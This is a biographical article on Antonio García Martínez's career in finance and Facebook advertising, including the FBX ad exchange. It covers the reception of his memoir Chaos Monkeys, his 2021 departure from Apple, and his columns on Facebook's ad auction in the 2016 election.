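# Antonio García Martínez: his career in finance, online advertising and crypto, and his public commentary

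## From Berkeley physics to Goldman Sachs, AdGrok and Facebook, to 2013

Antonio García Martínez is an American advertising technologist and writer. He priced credit contracts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and later co-founded AdGrok, a small advertising company. From 2011 to 2013 he worked at Facebook, where he led the team that first opened its ad space to instant, automated bidding by outside firms. His memoir, *Chaos Monkeys* (2016), covers those years. Apple hired him in 2021 and parted ways with him within weeks, after employees protested about the book. He then founded Spindl, an advertising company for crypto applications, which the crypto exchange Coinbase bought in January 2025.

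Most of the detail about his early career comes from García Martínez himself. In Software Engineering Daily's *Episode 939* (2019), a podcast interview, he said he had reconstructed the memoir's timeline from emails and messages, day by day over three years, but had interviewed almost none of the people in it. He also conceded that his picture of Facebook's strategy was probably one-sided, because as a mid-level product manager he attended only some of the meetings. Trade reports from the time provide an outside check on AdGrok's product, its sale and the Facebook auction, but the details of his time at Goldman Sachs and his reasons for leaving each employer come mostly from him alone.

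### Berkeley and Goldman Sachs

García Martínez spent what he called "five flailing years" in the physics doctoral programme at the University of California, Berkeley, and did not finish. He used the phrase in a July 2010 post on AdGrok's blog, *Why founding a three-person startup with zero revenue is better ...*, which explained why he preferred his new company to Goldman. His *Biography*, an undated page on his own website, adds that he changed thesis topic three times. He told Software Engineering Daily that he "dropped out", but C2SV's *Antonio García Martínez* (2016), a speaker's profile for a San Jose technology festival, described him as "still officially on leave" eleven years after he moved to New York. Both may be accurate, since a student can leave for good without formally withdrawing.

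He credits the move to *Liar's Poker*, Michael Lewis's memoir of bond trading in the 1980s. Lewis meant the book as a warning, but many readers took it as encouragement to go into finance. In September 2005 García Martínez joined Goldman's corporate credit desk as a pricing quant, building mathematical models to price financial contracts, mainly credit derivatives. The value of a credit derivative depends on whether a borrower defaults, or on how likely a default seems. In the most common kind, the credit-default swap, one party pays a regular premium and the other covers the loss if a named company fails to pay its debts.

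As a simplified example of the job, suppose a swap covers $10 million of a company's bonds for one year, the company has a 2 percent chance of defaulting, and bondholders would recover 40 percent of their money if it did. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.60 × $10 million, or $120,000, so the seller breaks even at a premium of about 1.2 percent. A working model has to do this for many years and many companies at once. Quants also infer the chance of default from the premiums that traders are already paying, then use it to price contracts that seldom trade. García Martínez's own assignment covered the shares of the same companies as well as their debt. Quants also have to tell the traders how much the desk stands to lose if prices move, and in the AdGrok post he recalls the demand for this risk report least fondly. He praised SecDB, Goldman's in-house system for pricing and risk, on which a change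 made in New York reached London and Tokyo almost at once.

He left Goldman Sachs in March 2008. On his website he presents the decision as a calculation that, with Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsing, finance was finished for a while, and the venture capital around San Francisco looked like the only money the mortgage bubble had missed. Bear Stearns did fail that March, but Lehman lasted until September, so its collapse can't have influenced his decision. In the 2010 post he wrote instead about how miserable the work was, describing it as done by failed scientists who served the demands of traders. By then he had a startup to promote, and contempt for Wall Street appealed to readers. The two motives are compatible, and neither account involves his being dismissed.

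### Adchemy and AdGrok

In April 2008 he started as a research scientist at Adchemy, a digital marketing company in Foster City, California. His job was to predict what web users would do, estimate what showing them an ad was worth, and work out how much to bid for it. He has since said that finance and advertising are the same business of turning code and data into money. The arithmetic is similar, since both quants and advertisers multiply the chance of an event, such as a default or a sale, by the money it would lose or make them.

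He left in May 2010 with two colleagues, Matthew McEachen and Argyris Zymnis, to start AdGrok. They had been accepted by Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives new companies a little money and a few months of advice in return for a small stake, then introduces them to investors at a "Demo Day". García Martínez told Wade Roush, in Xconomy's profile *AdGrok's Grandiose Proposition* (2010), that the three had applied "on a lark" and that being accepted gave them the nerve to resign. He also told Roush that the idea had grown out of lunch-hour talk at Adchemy. On his website, he says instead that the founders pitched a doomed scheme for local businesses and that the advertising tool emerged later.

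That tool dealt with search advertising, which Google sold through a system then named AdWords. An advertiser picks keywords and states the most it will pay for a click. When somebody searches for one of those words, Google holds an auction among the advertisers who chose it, and an advertiser pays only if the searcher clicks its ad. Google ranks the ads by multiplying each bid by a relevance score, so the highest bid does not always win. In an invented example, one shop bids $2.00 for "sofa" with a relevance score of 4, and another bids $1.50 with a score of 8. The first shop's total is 8 and the second's is 12, so Google puts the second on top. That shop then pays roughly the least that would have kept it there, about $1.00.

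A large advertiser can employ people to manage thousands of such bids, but a furniture shop with one owner can't. García Martínez complained to Xconomy that Google had replaced the ad salesman with a different middleman, the professional campaign manager. AdGrok built the GrokBar, a Firefox extension, for such shops. When the shop owner opened the sofas page of her site, a panel slid out showing the keywords she was bidding on for sofas, what each had cost and how many visitors it had brought. She could edit the ad or add keywords in the panel. The software also made suggestions, such as how far to raise the bid on "sofa" to reach the first page of results, or trying "divan" and "chaise". It then sent her changes to Google.

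AdGrok charged nothing during its test period. The founders expected to eventually charge about 5 percent of a customer's AdWords spending, while Xconomy reported that agencies typically charged 20 percent. García Martínez estimated that AdGrok's market, small and medium-sized businesses, made up only about a tenth of AdWords spending. He later wrote that the tool never made "a dime".

The blog did better. His posts on Goldman, on New York's failings as a technology city and on how much money a founder needs to retire at thirty drew hundreds of comments, and he told Xconomy that the New York post alone brought tens of thousands of page views and many sign-ups. On his website he credits the blog with the first meeting at Twitter. The same page gives only his side of a lawsuit by his former employer. He calls the suit vindictive and says the founders narrowly survived it, partly by lying.

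The sale divided the company. Facebook wanted García Martínez but not his partners, he told Software Engineering Daily, while Twitter wanted all three. He was sure that Facebook would outgrow Twitter, so he tried to arrange for Twitter to take the company and his partners while he went to Facebook alone. He had to withdraw from the Twitter talks because he was joining a competitor. He assumed the deal was safe, but his partners went through another month in which it nearly collapsed several times. He admits that his memoir glosses over this period. The founders did not speak for a while.

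Reports from the time support this outline. Adweek's *Facebook hires and departures* dated his arrival at Facebook to April 2011, and AdGrok announced its sale only at the end of May. That gap allows for the bad month, though Adweek placed the sale before his move. A Twitter spokesman confirmed the split to the news agency whose story Fox Business ran as *Twitter Acquires Online Ad Team to Help With Monetization*. Twitter gave no price, but TechCrunch reported less than $10 million. ClickZ's *Twitter Buys Keyword Bidding Platform AdGrok* added that AdGrok would close its service by 30 June, so Twitter was buying engineers and had no plans for the GrokBar. Silicon Valley calls such a purchase an "acquihire", and García Martínez regards most of them, including his own, as failures with a good hiring package attached.

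### Facebook's data and the decision to look outside

At Facebook he became the first product manager for ad targeting, deciding what the engineers should build to match ads with people. The ads team had about thirty engineers. For most of a year they fed everything Facebook knew about its users into the targeting system, including posts, check-ins, shared links and Likes, to see whether ads would sell better. García Martínez wrote that almost none of it raised revenue substantially, though in a 2016 AdExchanger interview, *From 'Chaos Monkeys' Author Garcia Martinez, An Insider's Unvarnished Take*, he recalled small gains in the click-through rate. This rate, the share of ad showings that lead to a click, was below 1 percent to begin with.

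His verdict concerned performance advertising, which advertisers buy and judge by measured results such as clicks or purchases. Someone who likes a golfer's page may not intend to buy clubs this month, whereas someone who put a set in an online basket yesterday very probably does, but the shop had that information and Facebook didn't. Likes might still have been enough for a company that only wanted golfers to know its name.

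By early 2012 Facebook was about to go public, its revenue growth was slowing, and managers wanted new ideas quickly. García Martínez prepared slides for a meeting with the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. The proposal was to let advertisers use outside data, such as browsing and shopping histories, to aim ads at people on Facebook. Another option was to also use the data Facebook collected through Like buttons on other companies' websites, which he estimated covered about half the web in a country like the United States. Facebook's terms had so far ruled out commercial use of that data. Zuckerberg asked whether the button data would make more money, was told it probably would not make much difference, and approved the plan without it. The memoir is the only source for this meeting, but its account is consistent with Facebook's results for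 the third quarter of 2012, which listed two products built on outside data, Custom Audiences and Facebook Exchange (FBX), among the company's launches.

### How FBX sold a slot

FBX used real-time bidding, an automatic auction for one ad slot held as a page loads. García Martínez says he and three others built it from Google's specification for such auctions, inventing only the extra parts a social network needed. Advertisers used it mainly for retargeting, which means showing people ads based on what they did earlier on another site.

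A sale began outside Facebook, when a shopper looked at a pair of boots in an online shop and left without buying. The shop had hired a demand-side platform, a firm that bids in ad auctions for advertisers. The platform stored a cookie, a small file with an identifying number, in the shopper's browser. It recorded the boots under that number, then matched the number with Facebook's so that both companies could refer to the same browser. *Rajiv Dingra on FB's real-time bidding ad exchange*, a step-by-step explanation for advertisers, describes what they exchanged as an anonymous ID.

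When the shopper next opened Facebook on a computer, Facebook sent the bidding firms a bid request, a message announcing a free ad slot and giving the matched ID. Each firm looked up the ID, worked out what the slot was worth to its clients and replied with a price, all within a fraction of a second. Facebook then showed the winner's ad. On most exchanges the bidding firm delivers the ad from its own servers, but Facebook delivered the ads itself. BBB National Programs' *Accountability Program Brings AdChoices Icon to Facebook Exchange (FBX)* (2013), a review by an industry self-regulator, explained that Facebook did this because a firm that delivered its own ads could have learned about users' Facebook profiles and targeted them with ads elsewhere. The design also kept Facebook from seeing the advertisers' browsing records.

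The numbers in this example are invented. The shoe shop makes $40 on a pair of boots. Its bidding firm expects 0.5 percent of people who looked at the boots to click on a reminder, and 4 percent of those who click to buy. One showing is then worth 0.005 × 0.04 × $40, or 0.8 cents. Advertisers quote prices per thousand showings, or CPM, so the firm bids $8. The same person has abandoned a search for flights to Hawaii. The travel site makes $100 on a booking, and its bidding firm expects 0.4 percent to click and 3 percent of those to book, so a showing is worth 1.2 cents and the firm bids $12. A third bidder has no cookie in this browser, knows nothing about the person, and bids $0.50. Nearly all of the difference between that bid and the travel site's comes from knowing about the Hawaii search. The travel site wins. If the winner pays the runner-up's bid, a common rule in such auctions at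 the time, a hundred thousand showings like this one cost it $800 and bring about twelve bookings, worth $1,200.

In June 2012, AdExchanger's *Facebook To Allow Real-Time Bidding, Launches 'Facebook Exchange'* also used Hawaii as an example to distinguish FBX from Facebook's ordinary advertising. Through FBX, a travel site could target people who had abandoned a search for Hawaii but not people who "like" Hawaii, while Facebook's own targeting allowed the reverse. Minto (2012), writing for an advertising agency in *Facebook Exchange*, noted that advertisers could bring their own data to Facebook but could not take any of Facebook's data away. In a September 2012 post, copied in *Facebook Exchange (FBX)ロゴ発表* (2012), Facebook recommended FBX to advertisers who wanted sales on their own sites, and its native tools to those who wanted to make a brand known and liked.

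Custom Audiences used outside data differently. The advertiser gave Facebook a customer list, such as a mailing list, and Facebook found the matching accounts. No outside firm had to recognise a browser or bid on each ad impression. The list was slower to update than a cookie, which could record an abandoned basket within minutes, but it was tied to accounts that people used on both computers and phones.

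### What FBX achieved, and why it closed

Facebook announced the test in June 2012 with eight bidding firms and ended it on 13 September with fifteen. Several firms published results that day, and AdExchanger collected them with some scepticism in *Partners Share Results as Facebook Exchange Exits Beta*. AdRoll claimed an average return of sixteen times the money spent, and Triggit claimed four times the return of its campaigns elsewhere. Both sold FBX campaigns, so they had an interest in reporting good results. None of the firms compared FBX with Facebook's ordinary ads, and the results didn't include prices or click-through rates.

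Retargeting also looks more effective than it is, because people who have nearly bought something often come back unprompted. Triggit's most useful figure was therefore a comparison with people who saw no FBX ads. People who saw the ads were 18 to 30 percent more likely to buy or sign up. Taken at face value, this means roughly four in five buyers who saw an ad would have bought anyway. The ads may still have paid for themselves, but a return that counts every buyer exaggerates their effect.

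The evidence is against the claim, made in Marketplace's *Chaos monkeys are driving innovation in Silicon Valley* (2016), that FBX saved Facebook after the share sale. García Martínez himself said in a 2016 radio interview with Knowledge at Wharton that the shift to mobile phones, rather than his team's technology, had rescued the company. He remembers a target of $100 million for FBX in 2012, while the research firm eMarketer had put Facebook's advertising revenue for 2011 at about $4 billion. Sandberg told investors in 2013 that FBX was "actually a very small part of our business", according to AdExchanger's *RIP FBX*. FBX was important to the companies that specialised in retargeting, some of which rebuilt their business around it.

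FBX sold ad slots on desktop computers but not on phones, where cookies were of little use in apps. In his memoir, García Martínez describes a meeting with Sandberg at which Facebook decided against a mobile version. He told AdExchanger that this was the "death knell". In October 2013 Facebook released its own retargeting tool, which covered phones and computers and bypassed the outside bidders. Google's buying service, which had not been part of FBX at the start, joined that same month. In February 2015 Facebook dropped more than half of the bidding firms, and in May 2016 it announced that FBX would close on 1 November.

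Facebook explained that its users had moved to phones, which by then brought in 82 percent of its advertising revenue. It pointed advertisers to Custom Audiences and to Dynamic Ads, which automatically show people products they have looked at. Meyer (2016), in *Here's Another Sign Facebook Is All In On Mobile*, suggested that control over data and the advertising market was also a factor. Facebook's explanation is true but omits that the company itself chose to limit FBX to the desktop. García Martínez, who opposed that choice, conceded that Facebook might have been right to ship a worse product that it controlled.

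He had left Facebook long before then, in April 2013. Adweek reported his departure without giving a reason. When his memoir appeared three years later, KQED's *Former Facebook Employee Unfriends Silicon Valley in Memoir 'Chaos Monkeys'* (2016) said he had been fired, and his British publisher wrote in Penguin's *Chaos Monkeys* that Facebook forced him out after a "bitter internal product war". He told AdExchanger that he had staked his career there on outside bidding and lost his job when it lost out. These versions agree, but they all come from him or from the promotion of his book, so the dismissal is well attested only as his own account.

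His role in FBX is better documented. Adweek called him its creator when he left Facebook, before his memoir was published. When Coinbase bought Spindl, its announcement, reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *Coinbase to Acquire Onchain Ads and Attribution Platform Spindl*, also credited him with shipping Facebook's first keyword targeting and audience targeting. His job makes that plausible, but Coinbase had reason to praise what it was buying, and the reports from 2012 and 2013 connect him only with FBX. His work on the exchange led directly to his next position, advising Nanigans, one of the firms that bid on it, on social advertising and real-time bidding.

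## Chaos Monkeys and the dispute over his hiring at Apple, 2016 to 2021

On 28 June 2016, HarperCollins published *Chaos Monkeys: Obscene Fortune and Random Failure in Silicon Valley*, a memoir that is the source of much of what is known about his early career. A British edition, subtitled *Inside the Silicon Valley Money Machine*, followed two days later. The book runs to about 500 pages and became a New York Times bestseller. Five years later, one paragraph of it was central to his departure from Apple.

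Chaos Monkeys is named after Chaos Monkey, a program Netflix wrote to shut down its own servers and check whether films would keep playing when machines failed. García Martínez told Knowledge at Wharton that Silicon Valley does the same to society. In his analogy, Uber pulls the plug on taxis and Airbnb on hotels, and everyone sees how well the rest of the system copes. The comparison is a little generous to the startups, because Netflix shuts down only its own servers, while Uber affects taxi drivers who never agreed to be tested.

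### What he wrote about startups and Facebook

The book opens with the meeting at which Zuckerberg approved the use of outside data, then goes back to García Martínez's time at Goldman Sachs and continues chronologically. *The Silicon Valley We Don't Want to Have* (Campbell, 2017), a review for an Australian telecommunications journal, estimated that about 40 percent of the book covers the founding and sale of AdGrok.

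García Martínez's main claim about startups is that founders get further by persuading people than by making anything useful. The publisher's summary, reprinted in LitLovers' *Chaos Monkey*, includes his brief account of Silicon Valley: investors have more money than time, employees have more time than money, and entrepreneurs go between them. If that is right, investors can't examine every company closely and have to rely on signs that somebody else has, such as a place at Y Combinator, which gives founders a reason to influence those signs. He offers himself as an example, admitting that he once manipulated the numbers he gave AdGrok's investors, which he calls "cooking the books in the worst form". He justifies this by saying that the alternative was to give up.

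He also rejects the idea that Silicon Valley rewards merit. In his view, people who say it does have usually profited from luck, membership in a privileged group, or a trick they have kept quiet about. David Streitfeld remarked that AdGrok had benefited from all three in his New York Times review, which also ran in Business Standard as *In the engine room of the start-up economy*. One three-person company shows that founders can raise money and sell their company this way. It is weak evidence of how many do, although García Martínez had also watched other founders closely in Y Combinator.

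García Martínez describes Facebook as a company of "true believers" who cared more about its mission than about money. When Google launched a rival network, Google Plus, in mid-2011, Zuckerberg declared a "lockdown" and teams worked through nights and weekends. Soon after Zuckerberg gave a speech, posters with the Latin for "Carthage must be destroyed" appeared all over the office. They were made by an in-house print shop that García Martínez called Facebook's "ministry of propaganda". The posters reminded him, as the son of Cuban exiles, of those of Che Guevara and Fidel Castro that his cousins saw in Havana.

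Other stories describe how Facebook won and enforced loyalty. He told Knowledge at Wharton that new engineers received a copy of the site's code and a list of bugs to fix on their first day, and that this early trust made them feel responsible for the company. According to Vault's *The New Tell-All Memoir That Facebook Doesn't Want You to Read*, he also recounts an email Zuckerberg sent to the whole office, with the subject line "please resign", about an employee who had betrayed the firm.

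García Martínez credits Zuckerberg with a kind of genius for building a culture at Facebook that put engineers first, and Campbell noticed his grudging respect for Sandberg's management. In the London Review of Books in 2017, John Lanchester drew on him to argue that the film *The Social Network* misrepresents Zuckerberg as a programmer with no feel for other people.

In *Chaos Monkeys*, García Martínez is harsh about almost everyone, including himself. He dedicates the book to his enemies, saying he could not have written it without them, and describes himself as "wholly devoid of most human boundaries or morality". Although he made his living in advertising, he writes that marketing is like sex because "only losers pay for it". He defends the book's tone by saying that a cynic is a disappointed idealist.

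### The reviews

Three writers for The New York Times praised *Chaos Monkeys* in 2016. Streitfeld compared it to *Liar's Poker*, the memoir that had sent García Martínez to Wall Street, and said nothing he had read gave a better sense of working inside a startup. He complained that it had too many footnotes and too much about advertising technology, but too little about where that technology might lead. Andrew Ross Sorkin called it the most fun business book he had read that year, and expected some people to hate it. Jonathan Knee, in *'Chaos Monkeys' Is a Guide to the Spirit of Silicon Valley*, thought the book mattered because so many business graduates were choosing small companies over banks and consultancies, and it gave readers a way to examine that world honestly.

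Bloomberg Businessweek's reviewer, Ellen Huet, found García Martínez rude but shrewd, and liked that he described the daily flattery and infighting that most founders leave out of their stories. The publisher promoted the book with a line from TechCrunch, which called it the year's "best non-business book about business", and one word from the Financial Times, "Brilliant". Publishers choose quotations to sell copies, so these are poor evidence of what the reviewers thought overall.

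Hope King made the sharpest early criticism in CNN's *New book compares Facebook's culture to fascism but fails to prove it* (2016). She thought the book read like years of blog posts "from a scorned man", and complained that only a third of it concerned Facebook. Her main objection was to the comparison with fascism. She wrote that, apart from the office decoration, García Martínez describes nothing unusual that Facebook did to suppress its employees, and that most offices have slogans and house rules. Facebook declined to comment.

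King is right about fascism. The "please resign" email is the closest these stories come to repression, and many companies threaten people who betray their confidence. The comparison is more accurate as a description of how employees felt. Streitfeld read it that way, as a comparison to Cuba or to China around 1965, where people worked endlessly for the ideals of a leader nobody questioned. One large difference is that Facebook's engineers could resign and find another well-paid job.

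Neither Streitfeld nor King remarked on how the book treats women, though King found it unkind to nearly every character. But when the technology journalist Kara Swisher interviewed García Martínez soon after publication, he was already arguing that people had taken his sentence about Bay Area women out of context. Critics cited the same sentence online when he began writing for Wired magazine. In September 2017 Campbell quoted the passage at length and wrote that García Martínez's sexism extended to most of the professional women around him, with the exception of Sandberg. Campbell added that he could be accused of racism, because he seemed to find none of the Indian or Indian-American managers he met competent. Even so, Campbell recommended the book to policy makers as a warning about the business culture they were being urged to copy. Apple employees made the same charges of sexism and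 racism in 2021, more than three years later.

### Hired in April, gone by 12 May

Apple hired García Martínez as a product engineer on its advertising platforms team, which builds the technology behind the ads in the App Store, Apple News and the Stocks app. Nellis (2021) reported for Reuters that his LinkedIn profile listed an April start date. *Apple parts ways with employee amid backlash* (Axios, 2021) cited sources who said that he had started only the week before, in a lower-level engineering role. Either way, he worked there for six weeks at most.

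Business Insider reported the appointment on 10 May as a sign of Apple's growing ambitions in advertising. A Pixel Envy blogger, in *Apple Hires Antonio García Martínez*, asked how the hiring could have happened and called him "a walking pile of red flags". On 12 May a petition began to circulate inside Apple. Abril (2021), in the Fortune newsletter *Apple employee activism sparked over ex-Facebook hire (and dismissal)*, reported that employees had addressed it to Eddy Cue, the senior vice president in charge of internet software and services, and to the company's "champions" of inclusion and diversity. More than 2,000 people had signed it before The Verge published it that day.

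García Martínez was out of Apple within hours of employees calling for an investigation. The Verge's *'Misogynistic' Apple hire is out hours after employees call for investigation* reports that his account on Slack, Apple's internal chat system, was deactivated and that the advertising team learned at an emergency meeting that he would no longer be working there. Apple's public statement confirmed that he had left but did not use the word "fired". The company said that it had always tried to create a welcoming workplace and that behaviour which "demeans or discriminates against people for who they are has no place here".

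The petition, which AppleInsider's *Apple staffers demand investigation into recent 'misogynistic' hire* printed in full, called for an investigation into how Apple had missed or ignored his published views, and a plan to stop it happening again. The signatories asked what the personnel department would do to protect colleagues from public harassment and private bullying. They also demanded a promise that he, and anyone who shared his views, would have no part in hiring, interviews or performance decisions. Reuters' *'Chaos Monkeys' author calls Apple's statement on his departure defamatory* (2021) reported that the petition called for his sacking, but it contains no such demand, and asking Apple to keep him away from performance decisions makes sense only if he might have stayed.

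Below the letter, the employees listed quotations from the book and from interviews. In the best-known one, García Martínez praises a woman he had been seeing, a tall, tough British trader who had spent years backpacking through rough parts of the world. He calls most women in the Bay Area "soft and weak" and mocks their feminism as self-regarding. In an epidemic or an invasion, he says, the trader would be a useful ally, while they would be a burden to trade away for ammunition or fuel. Another passage, which the technology site Gizmodo quoted, complains that Facebook had few conventionally attractive women and that those few seldom dressed to show it.

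The letter accused him of racist as well as sexist remarks about former colleagues. Abril pointed to his description of East Palo Alto as a "slum". García Martínez adds in brackets that two of its schools are named after César Chávez and an African American astronaut, which a reader could easily take as a comment on who lived there.

### The arguments over his departure

After two days of silence, García Martínez wrote on Twitter on Friday 14 May that he had not "parted ways" with Apple and that the company had fired him in "a snap decision". He said Apple had recruited him and had enlisted a former colleague to persuade him to accept. He also said the company knew about his writing and had questioned his references at length about the book and what he was like at work. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, quoted him as saying that he had sold a home he built himself to take the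 job.

The employees' main question was whether Apple had missed his views or excused them. If his account of the references is accurate, Apple had looked into the book and hired him anyway. Apple declined to discuss the details. A commentator for UnHerd argued that the company must have known about a controversial bestseller, and so dismissed him to placate a mob. The timing supports this reading, because nothing about the book had changed since the job offer, and the decision came on the same day as the petition and the press reports. But the references may have persuaded a few managers, while senior executives learned of the passages only on 12 May.

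He said Apple's statement was defamatory because it implied that he had behaved badly while working there. The sentence about demeaning behaviour doesn't name him, but Apple issued the statement to explain his departure, and a reader who knew nothing of the book could well conclude that he had mistreated a colleague. The petition made no allegation about his conduct at Apple.

He discussed the passage further in a live audio conversation on Twitter with Swisher and another technology journalist, Casey Newton. AppleInsider's *Ex-Apple employee Antonio Garcia Martinez speaks out on firing* reported that he called it a "paean" to the woman he was with, written in the exaggerated style of Hunter S. Thompson, the American journalist known for wild first-person reporting. His editor had wanted to cut the paragraph to save space, but he insisted on keeping it. He also conceded that "in retrospect,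 I would not have written it that way".

The employees had already addressed the point about context, writing that the full passage was "no less harmful". The context does change the paragraph's purpose, since a reader who sees only the famous sentence won't know that it is part of a compliment. But he makes the compliment by disparaging most other women in the region, and the passage about the British trader has no bearing on what he wrote about women at Facebook. He had also said that he was reporting attitudes common in the technology industry. The signatories replied that a man who repeats such stereotypes and earns money from them is taking part in the culture he describes.

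His defenders thought that Apple had punished him for literary writing. The journalist Matt Taibbi, who disclosed that he knew García Martínez, accused the company of hypocrisy. Apple had bought the headphone maker Beats for $3 billion and hired its co-founder, the rapper Dr. Dre, whose lyrics were far cruder about women than anything in *Chaos Monkeys*. García Martínez made the same comparison to Swisher and Newton. The comparison is a fair objection to Apple's statement, which allowed no exception for art, but a weaker defence of the book, because listeners don't expect a rap song to be an accurate report on the singer's colleagues. García Martínez had presented his memoir as a true account, reconstructed from emails and messages, and it included women he had worked with.

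The signatories' practical worry was about working beside him. They wrote that his presence would contribute to an "unsafe working environment", and specified that they meant harassment and bullying. The UnHerd commentator called this absurd because oil rigs are unsafe and offices are not, but that objection concerns physical danger. A woman on his team could reasonably wonder whether he would judge her work fairly, or whether she would appear in his next book. But the employees were predicting his conduct from a five-year-old book, while Apple had apparently asked people who had worked with him. Apple could have let him keep the job and addressed part of the worry by excluding him from hiring and performance decisions.

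Pirate Wires (2021), a newsletter critical of workplace activism, blamed the affair on "an extremely committed minority" of political employees. The signatories were a minority of Apple's staff of well over 100,000, but 2,000 signatures is a lot for a letter that had only begun to circulate that Wednesday.

### What followed inside Apple

Axios noted that Apple's employees rarely organised in public, let alone over a single appointment, whereas petitions were common at Google. Abril contrasted the quick result at Apple with slower campaigns elsewhere. Facebook's staff staged a virtual walkout in 2020 over Donald Trump's posts, but the company changed little until the Capitol riot about seven months later.

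A week after the petition, a group of Muslim employees wrote to Apple asking for a statement in support of Palestinians, and others wrote to object to its plan for returning to the office. All of these letters reached The Verge. Its reporter Zoë Schiffer, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Employees Are Writing Lengthy Internal Letters That Keep Getting Leaked*, described a slow change at a company whose staff had once been tight-lipped. Employees told her that the usual channels for complaints didn't work for broad cultural problems, and that Slack, which Apple had introduced in 2019, let them find one another.

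García Martínez, too, blamed Slack. In an interview with Taibbi, published as *Is Slack Destroying American Companies?* (Taibbi, 2021), he complained about "this business of Slack at work" and questioned whether it was wise to bring one's whole political, moral and religious self to the office.

Pixel Envy's blogger pointed out that the petition had led to García Martínez losing his job, but that nobody could say whether Apple had changed how it recruited or interviewed. Apple also did not issue the statement on Palestine. In August 2021 current and former employees started #AppleToo, a campaign that gathered workers' accounts of harassment and discrimination at the company. Some reports linked it to the May petition. The petition may have encouraged people to speak, but the campaign's complaints were about how Apple treated existing staff and did not depend on García Martínez's case.

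García Martínez told Swisher and Newton that a strict non-disclosure agreement kept him from saying more about how he had lost the job. There appears to be no public record of a lawsuit or a settlement. He said that the dispute had sharply increased sales of *Chaos Monkeys*, and that he planned to spend the next year on his newsletter.

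## Columns, The Pull Request, Moment of Zen and his views on AI, 2017 to 2026

García Martínez was writing about Facebook for newspapers and magazines well before Apple hired him. In May 2017 The Guardian published his column *I'm an ex-Facebook exec: don't believe what they tell you about ads*, which responded to a leaked presentation from Australia. Press reports on the leak said Facebook could tell when teenagers felt "insecure", "worthless" or "stressed". He wrote that his job for two years had been to turn Facebook's data into money "by any legal means". He told readers they could "blame me" if they saw ads on Facebook for things they had looked at or bought elsewhere.

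He had left the company four years earlier, so he could confirm what the targeting tools made possible but could only infer how Facebook's Australian staff had used them. Some people who repeated his account got it wrong. Truthdig's *Former Facebook Exec Claims the Tech Giant Can Influence Minds, Moods—and Elections* said that Facebook handed over its users' browsing histories, but in FBX the outside bidders supplied those records.

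### The Trump campaign's ad prices

His best-known column, WIRED's *How Trump Conquered Facebook Without Russian Ads*, appeared on 23 February 2018. It argued that the ads bought by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, had almost certainly mattered less in 2016 than the Trump campaign's skill with ordinary Facebook products. These included Custom Audiences, which matches a campaign's list of people to Facebook users, and Lookalike Audiences, which finds other users who resemble them. Privacy International's *Emerging analysis explains how Trump campaign used Facebook's tools to target users* noted that the Russians had used the same tools but had spent $100,000, while the campaign spent millions.

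The disputed part of the column was about Facebook's ad auction. Like Google, Facebook weighed each bid by how likely people were to respond to the ad. García Martínez argued that Trump's provocative ads drew more likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook's model therefore boosted Trump's bids. He wrote that Clinton was paying "Manhattan prices" for space on voters' phones while Trump paid "Detroit prices".

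In an invented example, the Trump and Clinton campaigns each bid $1 a click. Facebook expects 20 clicks from a thousand showings of Trump's ad and 10 from a thousand of Clinton's, so his bid is worth $20 per thousand showings and hers $10. Trump wins the slot, and if he pays just enough to beat her, his clicks cost about 50 cents each. Clinton would have to bid more than $2 a click to win it.

The next day Brad Parscale, who had run Trump's digital campaign, boasted on Twitter that its CPMs were "pennies in some cases" and that Clinton had probably paid 100 to 200 times more. Facebook replied within days, when Andrew Bosworth, who had overseen its ad business during the election, published a chart of both campaigns' average prices. In *CPM Comparison*, he wrote that Trump had paid slightly higher CPMs on most days of the general election period. Taken literally, this contradicts García Martínez,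 since CPM is the price of space on the screen.

However, the chart mixes different kinds of advertising, as WIRED pointed out in a follow-up summarised in the Benton Institute's *What Facebook Isn't Saying About Trump's and Clinton's Campaign Ads*. Most of the roughly $70 million that Trump's campaign spent on Facebook went on ads asking people to do something, such as donate, while Clinton's spending was more evenly divided between fundraising, persuasion and turnout. According to an internal Facebook paper, reported in the Benton Institute's *Trump's Campaign Said It Was Better at Facebook. Facebook Agrees*, ads asking people to act took 84 percent of Trump's budget and 56 percent of Clinton's. If those ads cost more to show, Trump could have paid less than Clinton for every kind of ad and still had the higher average price. The example below uses invented prices and, for simplicity, treats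 the paper's budget shares as shares of showings.

| | Trump | Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| CPM for ads that ask for an action | $10 | $12 |
| CPM for other ads | $4 | $5 |
| Share of showings that ask for an action | 84% | 56% |
| Average CPM | $9.04 | $8.92 |

The chart therefore doesn't establish whether Trump paid less for the same space. Officials from both campaigns did say after the election that he had consistently got lower prices, according to The Next Web (2020). Marketing Dive reported a Facebook spokesman's argument that polarising messages can cost more because people may leave the site when they see something they disagree with.

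García Martínez's account of the mechanism is plausible, but nothing he or Facebook published supports a price gap as large as his comparison to rents in Manhattan and Detroit suggests. Bosworth said that the auction rewarded good ads and penalized bad ones by no more than 10 percent, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Takes Unusual Step Of Releasing CPMs Paid By Clinton And Trump*. If so, the best ad would have had an advantage over the worst of 1.1 to 0.9, or about 22 percent, far less than the difference in rents. Bosworth had an interest in playing the effect down, and Facebook did not release the data behind the chart. But García Martínez had no price data and was reasoning from how the auction worked. Law&Crime mistook him for a current "senior Facebook employee" and treated his column as confirmation from inside the company.

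He was more sceptical about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Trump and claimed to target voters by personality. In WNYC Studios' *How Facebook Helped Trump...Without Cambridge Analytica*, he said that the people who knew least about ads were the most convinced that ads had "supernatural powers". This scepticism fits his own disappointing results with Facebook's user data.

When Twitter banned political ads in 2019, García Martínez called the decision wrong. He told TheWrap, in *Former Facebook Product Manager on 'Ridiculous' Fears Over Campaign Ads*, that without paid ads only "the most extreme, viral political voices" would be heard. Ads let less provocative candidates buy an audience, although his WIRED column argued that they pay more for it than provocative candidates do.

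### The Pull Request

García Martínez started his newsletter, The Pull Request, before he went to Apple, and stopped writing it when he took the job there. The name is the programmers' term for a proposed change to shared code. The date of the first issue is uncertain, but he marked an anniversary in April 2022, which suggests the spring of 2021.

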